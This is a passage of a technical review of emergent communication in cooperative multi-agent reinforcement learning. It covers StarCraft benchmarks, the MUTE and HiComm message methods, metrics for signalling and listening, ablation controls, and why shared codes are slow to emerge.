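Ellis and colleagues tested how much SMAC agents need to observe. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only their own index and the current time step. These agents can't react to events in the battle, so they can only learn a fixed sequence of actions.

On four maps, MAPPO agents trained this way did as well as agents with their normal observations. On others, they won less often but still won many battles. This approach failed completely with both algorithms on only four maps. Most SMAC battles evidently play out in much the same way every time, so agents can largely memorise what to do, and an agent that can win without observing the battle doesn't need a teammate to describe it.

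SMACv2 prevents this by changing the teams and starting positions in every episode. After 10 million training steps, agents that saw only the clock hadn't learned a good policy on any map. But MAPPO, which uses information about the whole state during training, performed almost identically to IPPO, which doesn't, so the extra information brought little benefit.

Ellis and colleagues then hid enemies in a test with six allied units against five enemies. The first ally to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For each other ally, a single random draw makes that enemy visible as usual with probability $p$. Otherwise the enemy stays invisible to that ally for the rest of the battle, even at close range. Ellis and colleagues also removed the list of valid attacks that SMAC normally provides, because it would reveal which enemies were in range.

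Silent teams came close to solving the task in several cases at $p = 1$, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p = 0$. They did little better at $p = 0.5$. At that setting, an average of 3.5 of the six allies can see a given enemy, which makes it hard to concentrate fire on one target.

The drop from $p = 1$ to $p = 0$ shows how much hidden information can hurt a team that can't communicate. A message from the ally that sees the enemy could supply the missing information, but no team in this test had a communication channel, so the test doesn't show how much messages would reduce the drop.

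Ellis and colleagues infer from the result at $p = 0.5$ that a protocol would have to be fairly robust to help. But their test is only loosely comparable to an unreliable channel, because an ally that fails the random draw for an enemy never sees that enemy. If a channel loses half its messages at random and the sender repeats its report at every step, the chance that a teammate has received nothing after five steps is only 1 in 32.

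### What MUTE gains and what it removes

*MUTE*, from July 2026, compares methods with and without messages on ten tasks, with five seeds and 4 million training steps each. Four of the tasks are versions of Hallway and Traffic Junction, and two are StarCraft maps in which a scout that can't attack accompanies the fighters. The other four are the SMAC maps MMM2 and Corridor and two SMACv2 maps with ten units per side.

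MUTE starts with a team that sends everything and then removes the messages that contribute least to the return. Training has three stages:

1. For 2 million steps, the team learns with unrestricted messages. The architecture is MASIA's, with a small network added to write the messages.
2. For 0.5 million steps, another network learns to estimate the value of each message.
3. For 1.5 million steps, training shrinks low-value messages towards zero while keeping the agents' behaviour close to that of the original team.

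The value of agent $i$'s message is the difference that removing it makes to the team's estimated return:

$$\Delta Q_i = Q^*_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau, \mathbf a) - Q^*_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau, \tilde{\mathbf a})$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is the joint action with all messages present. In $\tilde{\mathbf a}$, the sender's action stays the same, but its teammates choose again without the message.

On the two-goal grid, suppose the team's estimated return is 0.90 when agent 1's message sends agent 2 to the free goal, and 0.60 without the message, because agent 2 would head for the same goal as agent 1. The message then adds 0.30. If agent 2 can already see agent 1 standing on a goal, it makes the same move with or without the message, so the message adds 0.

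By default, MUTE penalises every message whose estimated value is at or below the running average. If that average is 0.10, it keeps the first message and shrinks the second. A message that misleads its receiver has a negative value, so MUTE shrinks that too. The full loss in the third stage is

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M_{red}} \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta \sum_i \big(Q_i^* - Q_i\big)^2$$

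where $\mathcal M_{red}$ is the set of low-value messages and $Q_i^*$ comes from a frozen copy of the original team. The second term is essential. Without it, the win rate on MMM2 fell from about 95% to below 30% once removal began. Choosing messages well also matters: when MUTE removed the same share at random on the map with ten suicide units and a scout, the win rate was about 50% instead of 80%.

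The table gives MUTE's final win rates and the share of messages still sent. The last two columns show results with the threshold doubled, which removes more messages.

| Task | Wins (%) | Messages sent (%) | Wins, double threshold (%) | Messages sent, double threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 4 agents | 100 | 3 | 55 | 16 |
| Hallway, 7 agents in two groups | 100 | 10 | 59 | 13 |
| Traffic Junction, medium | 84 | 2 | 76 | 1 |
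| Traffic Junction, hard | 65 | 5 | 59 | 5 |
| MMM2 | 86 | 2 | 80 | 1 |
| Corridor | 72 | 1 | 49 | 2 |
| Scout and 10 suicide units against 1 | 74 | 8 | 39 | 0 |
| Scout and 2 fighters against 4 | 81 | 23 | 57 | 7 |
| SMACv2, Terran | 57 | 5 | 48 | 0 |
| SMACv2, Zerg | 55 | 3 | 54 | 0 |

MUTE removed between 77% and 99% of the messages, and at least 90% on nine of the ten tasks. Removing every message changed the win rate by only one point on the Zerg map, so the trained team hardly needed them there. With the ten suicide units, it cut the win rate from 74% to 39%, so the scout's information matters much more in that task.

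Only MUTE and MASIA won every time on Hallway. MUTE could do so with 3% of the messages, which is less surprising because here too, agents that can count steps could follow a timetable without sending messages.

On the junction, the cars see only their own cell and send only 2% of the messages, but this share may understate how much information they exchange, because silence can also be informative, as in the exclusive-or game. If a car sends a message on 5% of its steps, the choice between sending and staying silent can itself carry up to 0.29 bits per step.

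Corridor is the best test against a strong learner that doesn't use messages, in this case MAPPO. In the main comparison, MUTE won 73% of battles and MAPPO won 77%, but the difference is meaningless because MUTE's 95% confidence interval on this map is 27 points either way. After 2 million steps, MAPPO had won only 42%, and *MUTE* emphasises this figure because its own agents learn to fight only during the first 2 million steps. MUTE may learn faster, but it also collects experience during its third stage, so both methods used the full 4 million steps. MUTE stores and reuses old experience, while MAPPO doesn't, so messages may not be the reason for its faster start.

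On the Zerg map, MUTE won 55% of battles and MASIA 49%. On the Terran map, other baselines outperformed MUTE. *MUTE* attributes this to SMACv2's randomness, which makes agents adapt to new situations more than it makes them coordinate.

Removing messages sometimes lowers the win rate. On the map with ten suicide units, a team that kept nearly all its messages and trained for the full 4 million steps won 87% to 89% of battles, while MUTE won 77% in the same test. Some of that gap probably comes from MUTE's shorter fighting practice. When MUTE began removing messages after only 1 million steps of practice, its win rate fell to 48%.

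*MUTE* also proves an upper limit on how much removing messages can reduce the return, but the limit is too loose to be useful. One of its terms is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the team's value estimates. The smallest $\epsilon$ measured on a StarCraft map was 0.15. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, this term alone is 30, while a whole battle is worth only about 20.

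The other message methods often did worse than silent QMIX. *MUTE* places each method on a scale where silent QMIX scores 0 and MASIA scores 1. IC3Net, TarMAC and SMS, a method that estimates how much each message contributes, often scored well below 0. On one StarCraft map, the MUTE method took 8.1 hours to train, compared with 6.1 for QMIX and 2.0 for MAPPO.

### How much room there is between silence and full observation

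Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, compare message methods with both a silent team and a full-observation ceiling. A method's position between them is

$$\frac{W - W_{\text{silent}}}{W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{silent}}}$$

where $W$ is its win rate. A score of 1 means that the messages were as useful as seeing everything, and a score below 0 means that the team would have done better in silence.

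In HiComm, the receiver requests the information it needs. It chooses a type of unit, then a teammate to ask. The teammate picks one unit of that type from its own view and returns the raw data on it, such as position and health. The agents learn whom to ask and what to ask about, but the meaning of the answer is fixed, as in MASIA.

The SMACv2 tests had five units on each side, and training lasted 10 million steps. In the football task, three attackers with a limited view faced two defenders and a goalkeeper, and training lasted 5 million steps. CACOM and T2MAC are earlier communication methods. The figures are win rates in percent.

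| Task | Learner | Silent | CACOM | T2MAC | HiComm | Full observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | QMIX | 69 | 53 | 50 | 78 | 81 |
| Protoss | IPPO | 53 | 63 | 59 | 69 | 75 |
| Protoss | MAPPO | 56 | 66 | 63 | 72 | 78 |
| Terran | QMIX | 69 | 69 | 66 | 81 | 84 |
| Terran | IPPO | 56 | 66 | 63 | 72 | 78 |
| Terran | MAPPO | 50 | 59 | 56 | 66 | 72 |
| Zerg | QMIX | 44 | 46 | 44 | 56 | 63 |
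| Zerg | IPPO | 38 | 44 | 44 | 53 | 59 |
| Zerg | MAPPO | 44 | 50 | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Football | IPPO | 50 | 53 | 53 | 56 | 59 |
| Football | MAPPO | 59 | 63 | 66 | 66 | 69 |

On SMACv2, full observation adds 12 to 22 percentage points to the silent team's win rate, and HiComm adds 9 to 16. The gain is real but moderate, about the same size as the difference between silent learners. On the Protoss map, silent QMIX wins 69% of battles, the same as IPPO with HiComm. A paper that tested only IPPO would attribute the 16-point gain to messages, although switching to QMIX without messages gives the same gain.

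Messages can also lower win rates compared with QMIX. On the Protoss map, CACOM and T2MAC won 53% and 50% of games, against 69% for QMIX without messages. T2MAC sent 185 KB per receiver in each episode, almost as much as the 194 KB for full observation, yet the team with full observation won 81%. The low win rates evidently came from difficulty in learning to use the messages rather than from sending too little. Zhao and colleagues took most settings for the two methods from the original SMAC versions, so tuning them for SMACv2 might have narrowed the gap.

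The number of seeds isn't given, so small differences are hard to judge. The football figures are even less reliable because each is an average over 32 test games. The difference of three percentage points between CACOM and HiComm with IPPO is one game, and the gap between no communication and full observation is three games. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error for 32 games is about 9 percentage points.

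Zhao and colleagues' other task is a simulated company network in which six attacking agents learn against a fixed defender. With MAPPO, HiComm raised the average reward from 990 to 1,941, closing 85% of the gap to the 2,110 earned with full observation. But IPPO without messages earned 1,436, so the benefit of messages looks nearly twice as large against silent MAPPO as against silent IPPO.

The extra reward may also overstate how much better the attackers became. As a check, Zhao and colleagues counted how often the agents completed the final stage of an attack. Over 100 episodes, HiComm raised the count from 232 to 246, while full observation raised it to 497, so by this measure messages closed only about 5% of the gap.

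They also tested versions in which a trained encoder rewrote the answer before it reached the receiver. With IPPO, average reward fell from 1,527 to 844 when the encoder handled only the chosen entry, and to 961 when it summarised the sender's whole view, both far below the silent team's 1,436. But with MAPPO, the same two versions earned 1,544 and 1,109, more than the silent team's 990. CACOM and T2MAC, in which training also shapes what the messages contain, beat the silent team with both learners.

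### When messages help a team learn

Pina and colleagues justify MARC's extra training goal, in which messages should help predict each agent's next observation, by proving that

$$H(o \mid o^-) \;\ge\; H(o \mid o^-, m^-)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, $o$ is the next observation, and $o^-$ and $m^-$ are the previous observations and messages. This is true, but it holds for any messages at all, including random ones, for which the two sides are equal. So the case for MARC has to come from the experiments.

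On the SMAC map with three stalkers against five zealots, QMIX learned sooner with MARC, but VDN gained little. On MMM2, MARC clearly helped QMIX and helped VDN less. MARC helped most on a map with two large units against 64 small ones, where both learners improved faster and reached better final performance. MARC also had a clear lead on Traffic Junction and Lumberjacks.

Their predator-prey experiment, on the grid game from their 2024 study, varies the penalty for a failed attack by one agent (2, 3 or 4) and keeps the agents' view the same. A joint capture still earns the team 20. Agents trained without messages could succeed at a penalty of 2 but failed at 3 and 4, where MARC and CommNet were the only methods with messages that succeeded.

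Raising the penalty makes exploration riskier without hiding any more information from the agents. For an attack to gain reward on average, the chance that a teammate joins in must exceed 9% at a penalty of 2 and 17% at a penalty of 4. Early in training, when teammates still move almost at random, that chance can be too low, and agents can learn never to attack. Messages may help them get past that stage, even if a well-trained team could catch the prey without them.

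Results on the map with 64 small enemies suggest something similar. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX agents did well there when they could observe only the current timestep. Agents that can win by following a fixed sequence of actions need little information from their teammates. MARC's advantage on that map therefore probably comes from making a good policy easier to learn, and part of it may come from the prediction goal rather than the messages.

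## How can one tell that the messages cause the gain?

A team with a channel can get a higher return than a silent team even if its agents ignore every message, because the channel also adds weights and gradients and often brings more tuning. Agents that do use their messages may use them for something a silent team would have managed another way. Evidence that agents communicate therefore doesn't show that communicating raises their return.

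### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split communication into two parts. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening if messages change its behaviour. In symbols,

$$\underbrace{\bar m \not\perp \bar o \;\;\text{or}\;\; \bar m \not\perp \bar a}_{\text{signalling}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf 0) - \pi(o,m)\rVert_\tau > 0}_{\text{listening}}$$

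where $\bar m$, $\bar o$ and $\bar a$ are the sender's messages, observations and actions over an episode, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The second formula compares the receiver's expected behaviour after message $m$ with its behaviour after a blank message $\mathbf 0$.

On the two-goal grid, agent 1 signals if it sends a 1 whenever it sees the upper goal. Agent 2 listens if a 1 makes it turn towards the lower goal. Agent 1 can signal while agent 2 ignores the bit, and agent 2 can listen while agent 1 picks its bits at random.

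Listening in this sense is a weak requirement. Suppose agent 2 can receive eight messages, one of them silence, and goes up after silence and down after any of the other seven. It listens, but it only distinguishes silence from everything else. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, therefore count how many other messages would have led the receiver to act differently, and call this number sensitivity. After any of the seven messages, agent 2 has a sensitivity of 1, because only silence would have changed its move.

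### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small one-round games. Each agent has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of actions, and both agents see both tables. One agent sends a symbol, the other replies, and then both act at once. The games have two, four or eight actions per agent and four, six or ten symbols. The agents' interests only partly coincide, whereas agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, but the measurement problem is the same.

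When the payoffs never changed, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the environment drew new payoffs every round, their messages began to predict their actions. Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_a\sum_m p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The mutual information between an agent's message and its next action is 0 when the message is independent of the action, and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when there are two actions. It reached 0.20 in the two-action games, compared with 0.001 for random messages. One agent's messages clearly indicated its next move.

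Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs in which a random symbol replaced every message before the other agent could read it. They also tried leaving the message output untrained, and using separate networks for messages and actions. Here are the averages over ten seeds for the two-action games:

| Training | Speaker consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| Random symbols replace all messages | 0.20 | 1.42 |
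| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 1.41 |

The agents' messages indicated their moves just as clearly when no other agent could receive them, and the agents earned the same reward. The signalling came from the architecture, which computed the message and the action from the same last hidden layer. Training organises that layer by which action is best, so even an untrained message output tends to produce different symbols for different actions. RIAL and DIAL also use one network for both outputs, so the same effect could occur there.

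In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, each agent could already see both payoff tables, so it had little reason to listen to the other's messages. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict the other agent's action, and it did about as well without the message as with it. The messages gave the receiver no new information, so they couldn't help.

Other signalling scores are also incomplete. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how similar a sender's messages are for the same type of event. A sender that always transmits the same vector would get a perfect score, so the score should also compare messages sent for different types of event.

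### Measuring influence on the receiver

In an example episode from the same 2026 study, one predator finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts a message. A second predator, which cannot see, reverses direction at step 10. It might have turned anyway, so one can test whether the message mattered by replaying step 10 from the same state with a different message.

Causal influence of communication (CIC), which Lowe and colleagues proposed, does this systematically. For each test game $i$, it holds both agents' observations fixed, goes through every message the sender could send, and records how the receiver's action probabilities change:

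$$CIC = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_m\sum_a p_i(a,m)\,\log\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)}, \qquad p_i(a,m) = \pi_R(a\mid o_R,m)\,\pi_S(m\mid o_S)$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the sender's message policy and $\pi_R$ the receiver's action policy. Suppose the sender picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver goes down 90% of the time after a 1 and 10% of the time after a 0. The four joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so

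$$CIC = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

If the receiver goes down 60% of the time after a 1 and 40% after a 0, the result is 0.02. If it ignores the message, the result is 0.

In the games with random payoffs, the average was 1.408 with two actions. The published figures seem to include a constant offset of $\ln 4$, the logarithm of the number of symbols, because the lowest value in that table, for a message with no effect, is 1.386 instead of 0. Subtracting the offset leaves 0.022, about as much as in the 60/40 example. The excess is 0.005 with four actions and 0.000 to three decimals with eight.

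A measure of whether messages affect actions can miss the effect if it doesn't hold the receiver's situation fixed. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, counts how often each message goes with each receiver action across all games. In the exclusive-or game, when agent 2 receives a 1, it answers 1 if its own bit is 0 and 0 if its own bit is 1. Over many games, each message precedes each answer equally often, so instantaneous coordination is 0 even though agent 2 uses every message.

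The CIC formula also wrongly gives 0 on this game, because Agent 1 always sends its bit, so one message has probability 1 for any given observation. The same problem arises with DIAL, whose senders are deterministic in execution. One simple fix is to weight each message by how often the sender uses it over all games. The exclusive-or game then scores $\ln 2$, and a sender that never varies its message still scores 0.

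Measures that count co-occurrences also come out above zero by chance. Random messages had a speaker consistency of 0.001 in the two-action games but 0.016 in the eight-action games. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) therefore shuffle each agent's actions within an episode, recompute the score, and count a result only if it exceeds the average shuffled score.

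None of these scores measures whether the messages help, which requires comparing returns. If agent 1 sends the opposite of its bit and agent 2 trusts it, the repaired CIC is still $\ln 2$, the highest possible value with two messages, but the return is 0. The one-step version also misses messages that change what the receiver does several steps later.

### Blanking the messages or retraining without them

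There are two common comparisons. Write $\pi^{\text{msg}}$ for a team trained with messages, $\pi^{\text{silent}}$ for a team trained from scratch without them, and $\pi^{\text{msg}}_{\mathbf 0}$ for the first team with its messages blanked after training. Then

$$G_{\text{retrain}} = J(\pi^{\text{msg}}) - J(\pi^{\text{silent}}), \qquad G_{\text{blank}} = J(\pi^{\text{msg}}) - J(\pi^{\text{msg}}_{\mathbf 0})$$

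The second is a test-time ablation. It takes much less compute because it needs no further training, but it measures only how much this particular team now relies on its messages.

The two measures can differ in Hallway. Suppose two agents learn to wait until both have sent "ready" and then walk to the goal together. If the messages are blanked, both wait forever, and the return falls from 1 to 0. But a pair trained without messages can also earn 1 by following a timetable. In that case, $G_{\text{blank}} = 1$ and $G_{\text{retrain}} = 0$, because the first team depends on its messages even though the task can be solved without them.

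A team can even depend on messages that carry no information. In the DIAL example, agent 2 goes down after a 1 and up after a blank message. If agent 1 sends a 1 at every step whatever it sees, agent 2 learns nothing from the message, but blanking it still sends agent 2 up, to the goal its teammate is taking. Lowe and colleagues warn about this and recommend retraining, since neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on.

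*MUTE* tested trained teams on the StarCraft map Corridor by dropping a growing share of their messages and measuring the area under the curve of win rate against dropout. MASIA scored 0.074, an average win rate of less than 10%. TarMAC and IC3Net scored 0.000, although they may never have learned the map. Silent MAPPO teams won 77% of battles on Corridor, so MASIA's low score can't show that the map requires messages. Because MAPPO uses a different learning algorithm, the comparison also doesn't give $G_{\text{retrain}}$ for MASIA, which would require training a silent version of MASIA.

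The drop from blanking, $G_{\text{blank}}$, is an upper bound on the trained team's true advantage over the best silent team, because a team with blanked messages is itself silent and can't earn more than the best silent team. The drop may exaggerate this advantage, but a small drop rules out a large one. When Hill and colleagues blanked messages on a fully visible 6 × 6 grid, success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%, so messages added at most about one percentage point there.

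Retraining has a different weakness. If $s_{\text{msg}}$ and $s_{\text{silent}}$ are the amounts by which each trained team falls short of the best possible team of its kind, then

$$G_{\text{retrain}} = \Delta - s_{\text{msg}} + s_{\text{silent}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the value of communication. A silent team that learned badly inflates the gain, as in the lever game, where it did worse than picking levers at random. When $\Delta = 0$ but $G_{\text{retrain}}$ is positive, the channel made learning easier without being necessary. That can still be a good reason to use one.

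A researcher can make blanking fairer by changing what replaces the messages. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced them with zeros and with random values over 100 trials, and performance dropped significantly in both cases. Messages from other episodes would stay closer to what the receiver is used to, but they can mislead it, for instance by sending predators to where the prey was last episode. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another option, message-dropout, which drops incoming messages at random during training so that agents learn to act when some are missing.

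### What else comes with a channel

Even a team retrained without messages is a fair comparison only if it is otherwise identical to the communicating team. In practice, the two usually differ in several other ways.

Agents that communicate may earn higher returns partly because their networks are larger. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) made its silent baseline by removing CommNet's communication steps, which also removed their weights. On one of *MUTE*'s maps, MASIA, which communicates, has about twice as many parameters as QMIX, which does not (176,029 against 85,160). Lazaridou and Baroni note in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) that the extra capacity of a channel may help agents learn even if they never communicate through it.

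The simplest control is to enlarge the network without communication until the parameter counts match, as Pina and colleagues did in effect by testing three sizes. A stricter control is a placebo channel, which keeps the whole architecture but delivers random messages of the same length. *HAMMER* (2021), in which a central agent sends messages to the others, includes this test, and its agents did only slightly worse with random messages than when they learned independently. The environment should draw the random messages separately for each receiver, because two agents could use a shared random number to decide who goes where.

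The teams being compared may also differ in memory. Tessera and colleagues compared recurrent and memoryless versions of IPPO and MAPPO, all without messages, on 37 scenarios. Memory raised returns significantly in 16 of them, including all 12 StarCraft-style battles, but in none of the 16 Overcooked kitchens. On a StarCraft map, then, a recurrent team with messages would probably beat a memoryless team without them even if the messages were useless. Giving both teams the same recurrent layer controls for this. Testing all four combinations of memory and messages is better because it also shows whether messages only substitute for memory.

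The silent team used as a baseline may also have a channel that nobody intended. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and they must choose the better tool for the fruit. Even when the agents couldn't exchange symbols, memory improved their performance, and they used the choice to stop or continue at each turn as a crude signal. If the length of the exchange could carry information, the silent baseline should fix it.

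Unequal tuning can make messages appear to help when they don't. Suppose a researcher tries 27 configurations of a message method, all exactly as good as the silent baseline, and win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 27 single runs will be about 10 points above the average by luck. If the baseline runs once on default settings, the message method will appear to win by about 10 points on average. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* recommends tuning all baselines with the same compute budget. The final runs also need new seeds, so that the lucky run doesn't count as a result.

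With only a few seeds, a gain may easily be due to luck. Suppose each seed gives one run with messages and one without, and the two methods are equally good. The team with messages would still win every pair 1 time in 8 with three seeds, 1 time in 32 with five, and about 1 time in 1,000 with ten. Tessera and colleagues used ten seeds, paired the runs, and tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both the size and the direction of each difference.

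The effect of gradients on what the networks learn to represent is the hardest difference to remove. In DIAL, the gradient that arrives through the channel, $\mu_t^a\,\partial \hat m_t^a/\partial\theta$, updates the same weights $\theta$ that produce the sender's own Q-values. Foerster and colleagues designed this gradient to improve messages, but it could also help the sender extract better features from its observations and so act better by itself. The agents would then keep the gain even with the channel switched off.

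*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives direct evidence that a training objective attached to communication can raise returns without any messages. In its experiments, agents trained on a language objective but unable to send anything did better at the task than silent agents without that objective. One can control for this by giving the silent team every extra training objective that doesn't need a channel. To control for gradients that pass through the channel, one can have a separate network write the messages, so that the receivers' errors never reach the layers that choose the sender's moves. This may also make the messages worse, because the message network can't reuse those layers. A lower return with separate networks is therefore ambiguous, but an unchanged return is good evidence that the gain didn't come from shared features.

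### A convincing comparison

For a claim that messages raise a team's return on some task, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. Train a team with messages and a silent team from scratch, with the same learning algorithm, memory, extra objectives and number of environment steps.
2. Train a third team with a placebo channel, so that network size is equal.
3. Give each team the same number of tuning runs, then run the chosen settings on at least ten new, paired seeds.
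4. Add the strongest silent method from another family, such as MAPPO for a method built on QMIX, and a team with full observation.
5. Plot return against environment steps for every team, with confidence intervals.
6. In the trained team, replace the messages with zeros and with messages from other episodes, and measure influence on the receiver against a shuffled baseline.

The messages probably cause the gain if the communicating team beats the silent and placebo teams by more than the variation between seeds, and loses most of that lead when its messages are replaced. If the team also beats the strongest silent method, that is a practical reason to add the channel.

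## Why is a protocol slow to learn at first?

Sending informative messages doesn't raise the reward until a receiver acts on them, and acting on messages doesn't raise it until they carry information. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint exploration problem. Trial and error works well when one agent can change its behavior and see the reward rise, but a protocol requires matching changes in the sender and the receiver.

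On the two-goal grid, suppose agent 1 sees the upper goal, walks towards it and tries sending a 1. Agent 2 hasn't learned to react, so it walks to the same goal and the team loses 0.10. Foerster and colleagues point out that this discourages the sender from using that message again, even if the message was a good one. Learning is also hard for the receiver. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) notes that a sender's first signals are random, so a message doesn't change the probability of any hidden fact. In the worst case, every action then looks equally good to the receiver, and it can do no better than act at random.

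### A game small enough to solve by hand

Garrido-Merchán uses a game in which agent 1 sees whether the world is in state 0 or state 1, each with probability one half, and sends one bit to agent 2. Agent 2 then names a state, and the team earns 1 if the answer is right. Without communicating, a team can earn at most 0.5 on average, while a team with a working code earns 1.

To follow the start of learning, let agent 1 send the bit that matches the state with probability $\tfrac12+s$, and let agent 2 answer with the bit it received with probability $\tfrac12+l$. At $s=0$ the messages are random, and at $l=0$ agent 2 pays no attention to them. The answer is right if both agents keep the bit or both swap it, so the expected return is

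$$J = \left(\tfrac12+s\right)\left(\tfrac12+l\right)+\left(\tfrac12-s\right)\left(\tfrac12-l\right) = \tfrac12 + 2sl$$

and the two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2l, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l} = 2s.$$

The sender's incentive to signal is proportional to how much the receiver listens, and the receiver's incentive to listen is proportional to how much the sender signals. Early in training, the agents do little of either, so both incentives are close to zero and learning is slow.

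Suppose both agents start at 0.01 and follow these slopes exactly with a step size of 0.01, so each update multiplies $s$ and $l$ by 1.02. The return rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 in the first 100 updates, then reaches 1 in the next 98. Starting at 0.001 would add about 116 updates with almost no visible progress. If the agents lean in opposite directions, say $s=0.05$ and $l=-0.03$, the return starts slightly below 0.5. A shared code can't grow until the receiver reverses its lean, which takes about 35 updates. Over that time, the sender's lean shrinks only to about 0.04.

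Real learners have to estimate the slopes from rewards. At $l=0.01$, the matching bit leads to a right answer 51% of the time and the other bit 49%. Agent 1 would need about 5,000 tries of each bit for that difference to reach two standard errors. If agent 2 always followed the message, one try of each would show which bit is better.

### The equilibrium of random, ignored messages

At $s=l=0$, the sender's messages don't depend on what it has seen and the receiver's actions don't depend on the messages, so neither agent can raise the return by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling or pooling equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that adding a free channel to a game preserves all its equilibria, since the agents can play as before and treat the messages as noise.

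In the game above, this equilibrium is unstable, meaning that learning amplifies small changes in the two rules instead of undoing them. Any small $s$ and $l$ of the same sign grow. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) reports the same instability for replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread in a population according to their payoffs, and which is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code.

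The result changes when one state is more likely than the other. Suppose state 0 occurs 80% of the time, so agent 2 earns 0.8 by always answering 0. As with the rare bit in the exclusive-or game, a weakly informative message doesn't change agent 2's best answer. Agent 2 gains by listening only once agent 1's bit matches the state more than 80% of the time, but agent 1 has no reason to become that accurate while agent 2 always answers 0. Skyrms reports that such equilibria attract a region of starting points, which can be large depending on how unequal the probabilities are.

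Eccles and colleagues state that a receiver should ignore messages that are close enough to random if the task has a single, deterministic best policy without messages. Many realistic tasks probably meet this condition. For example, when an agent on the two-goal grid sees one goal and nothing else, walking towards it is usually the best action without a message.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that a run with an unused channel has converged to the wrong equilibrium and needs a way of choosing between equilibria, not a better optimiser. That seems right for the 80/20 game. But where the equilibrium is unstable, the run may just be slow to leave it, and more steps or a less noisy training signal could be enough.

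### What makes the equilibrium harder to leave

When communicating lowers an agent's payoff, an agent that starts doing it alone can end up worse off than if it had stayed silent. In one of Skyrms's examples, state 1 occurs a third of the time, sending signal 1 lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and paying attention to signals lowers the receiver's by 0.1. If the sender always uses the other signal, which has no penalty, and the receiver always plays for state 2, each earns 0.67 on average. With a perfect code each would earn 0.90, but whichever agent switches to the code first loses 0.1 on average until the other switches too.

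A penalty on messages can help agents learn a protocol, instead of slowing them down, if its size depends on what the sender has seen. Suppose signal 1 has no penalty in state 1 and a penalty of 0.3 in state 2, and signal 2 has the reverse. The sender then earns more by sending signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, even while receivers ignore it. Its signals therefore come to reveal the state, which gives receivers a reason to listen. A fixed penalty per message, the usual way to model bandwidth, doesn't have this effect.

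Agents that signal through their actions also lose reward until the receiver understands the signal. In a game from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender has to convey one of two equally likely messages through its choice of action. Its actions earn 4, 3 and 0, and the receiver earns $\zeta$ for guessing the message correctly. If the sender always takes the best action and the receiver guesses at random, the expected total is $4+\zeta/2$. If the sender uses the second-best action for one of the messages and the receiver understands, the expected total is $3.5+\zeta$. At $\zeta=2$ that is 5.5 instead of 5, but a sender that starts signaling before the receiver understands loses 0.5 on average. When $\zeta$ is below 1, not communicating earns more even if the receiver understands the signal.

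*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* analyses two learners that each receive a penalty for communicating. Early in training, their probabilities of signalling and listening change only by random drift, and must drift past a threshold before learning takes over. The time this takes grows exponentially with the penalty.

Exploration bonuses can have a similar effect. Many algorithms add a reward for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are, so that it keeps trying new things. Eccles and colleagues warn that on a communication channel this bonus pushes the sender back towards random messages. In the small game, suppose a right answer earns $R$ and both agents receive an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$. For small $s$ and $l$, the slopes become

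$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} \approx 2Rl - 4\beta s, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l} \approx 2Rs - 4\beta l.$$

If $\beta$ is at least $R/2$, the bonus outweighs the gain from a code, and the equilibrium becomes stable. With $R=1$, this would take an unusually large $\beta$. But if a right answer is worth only 0.02 of a long episode's return, $\beta=0.01$ is enough.

### Codes that stop halfway

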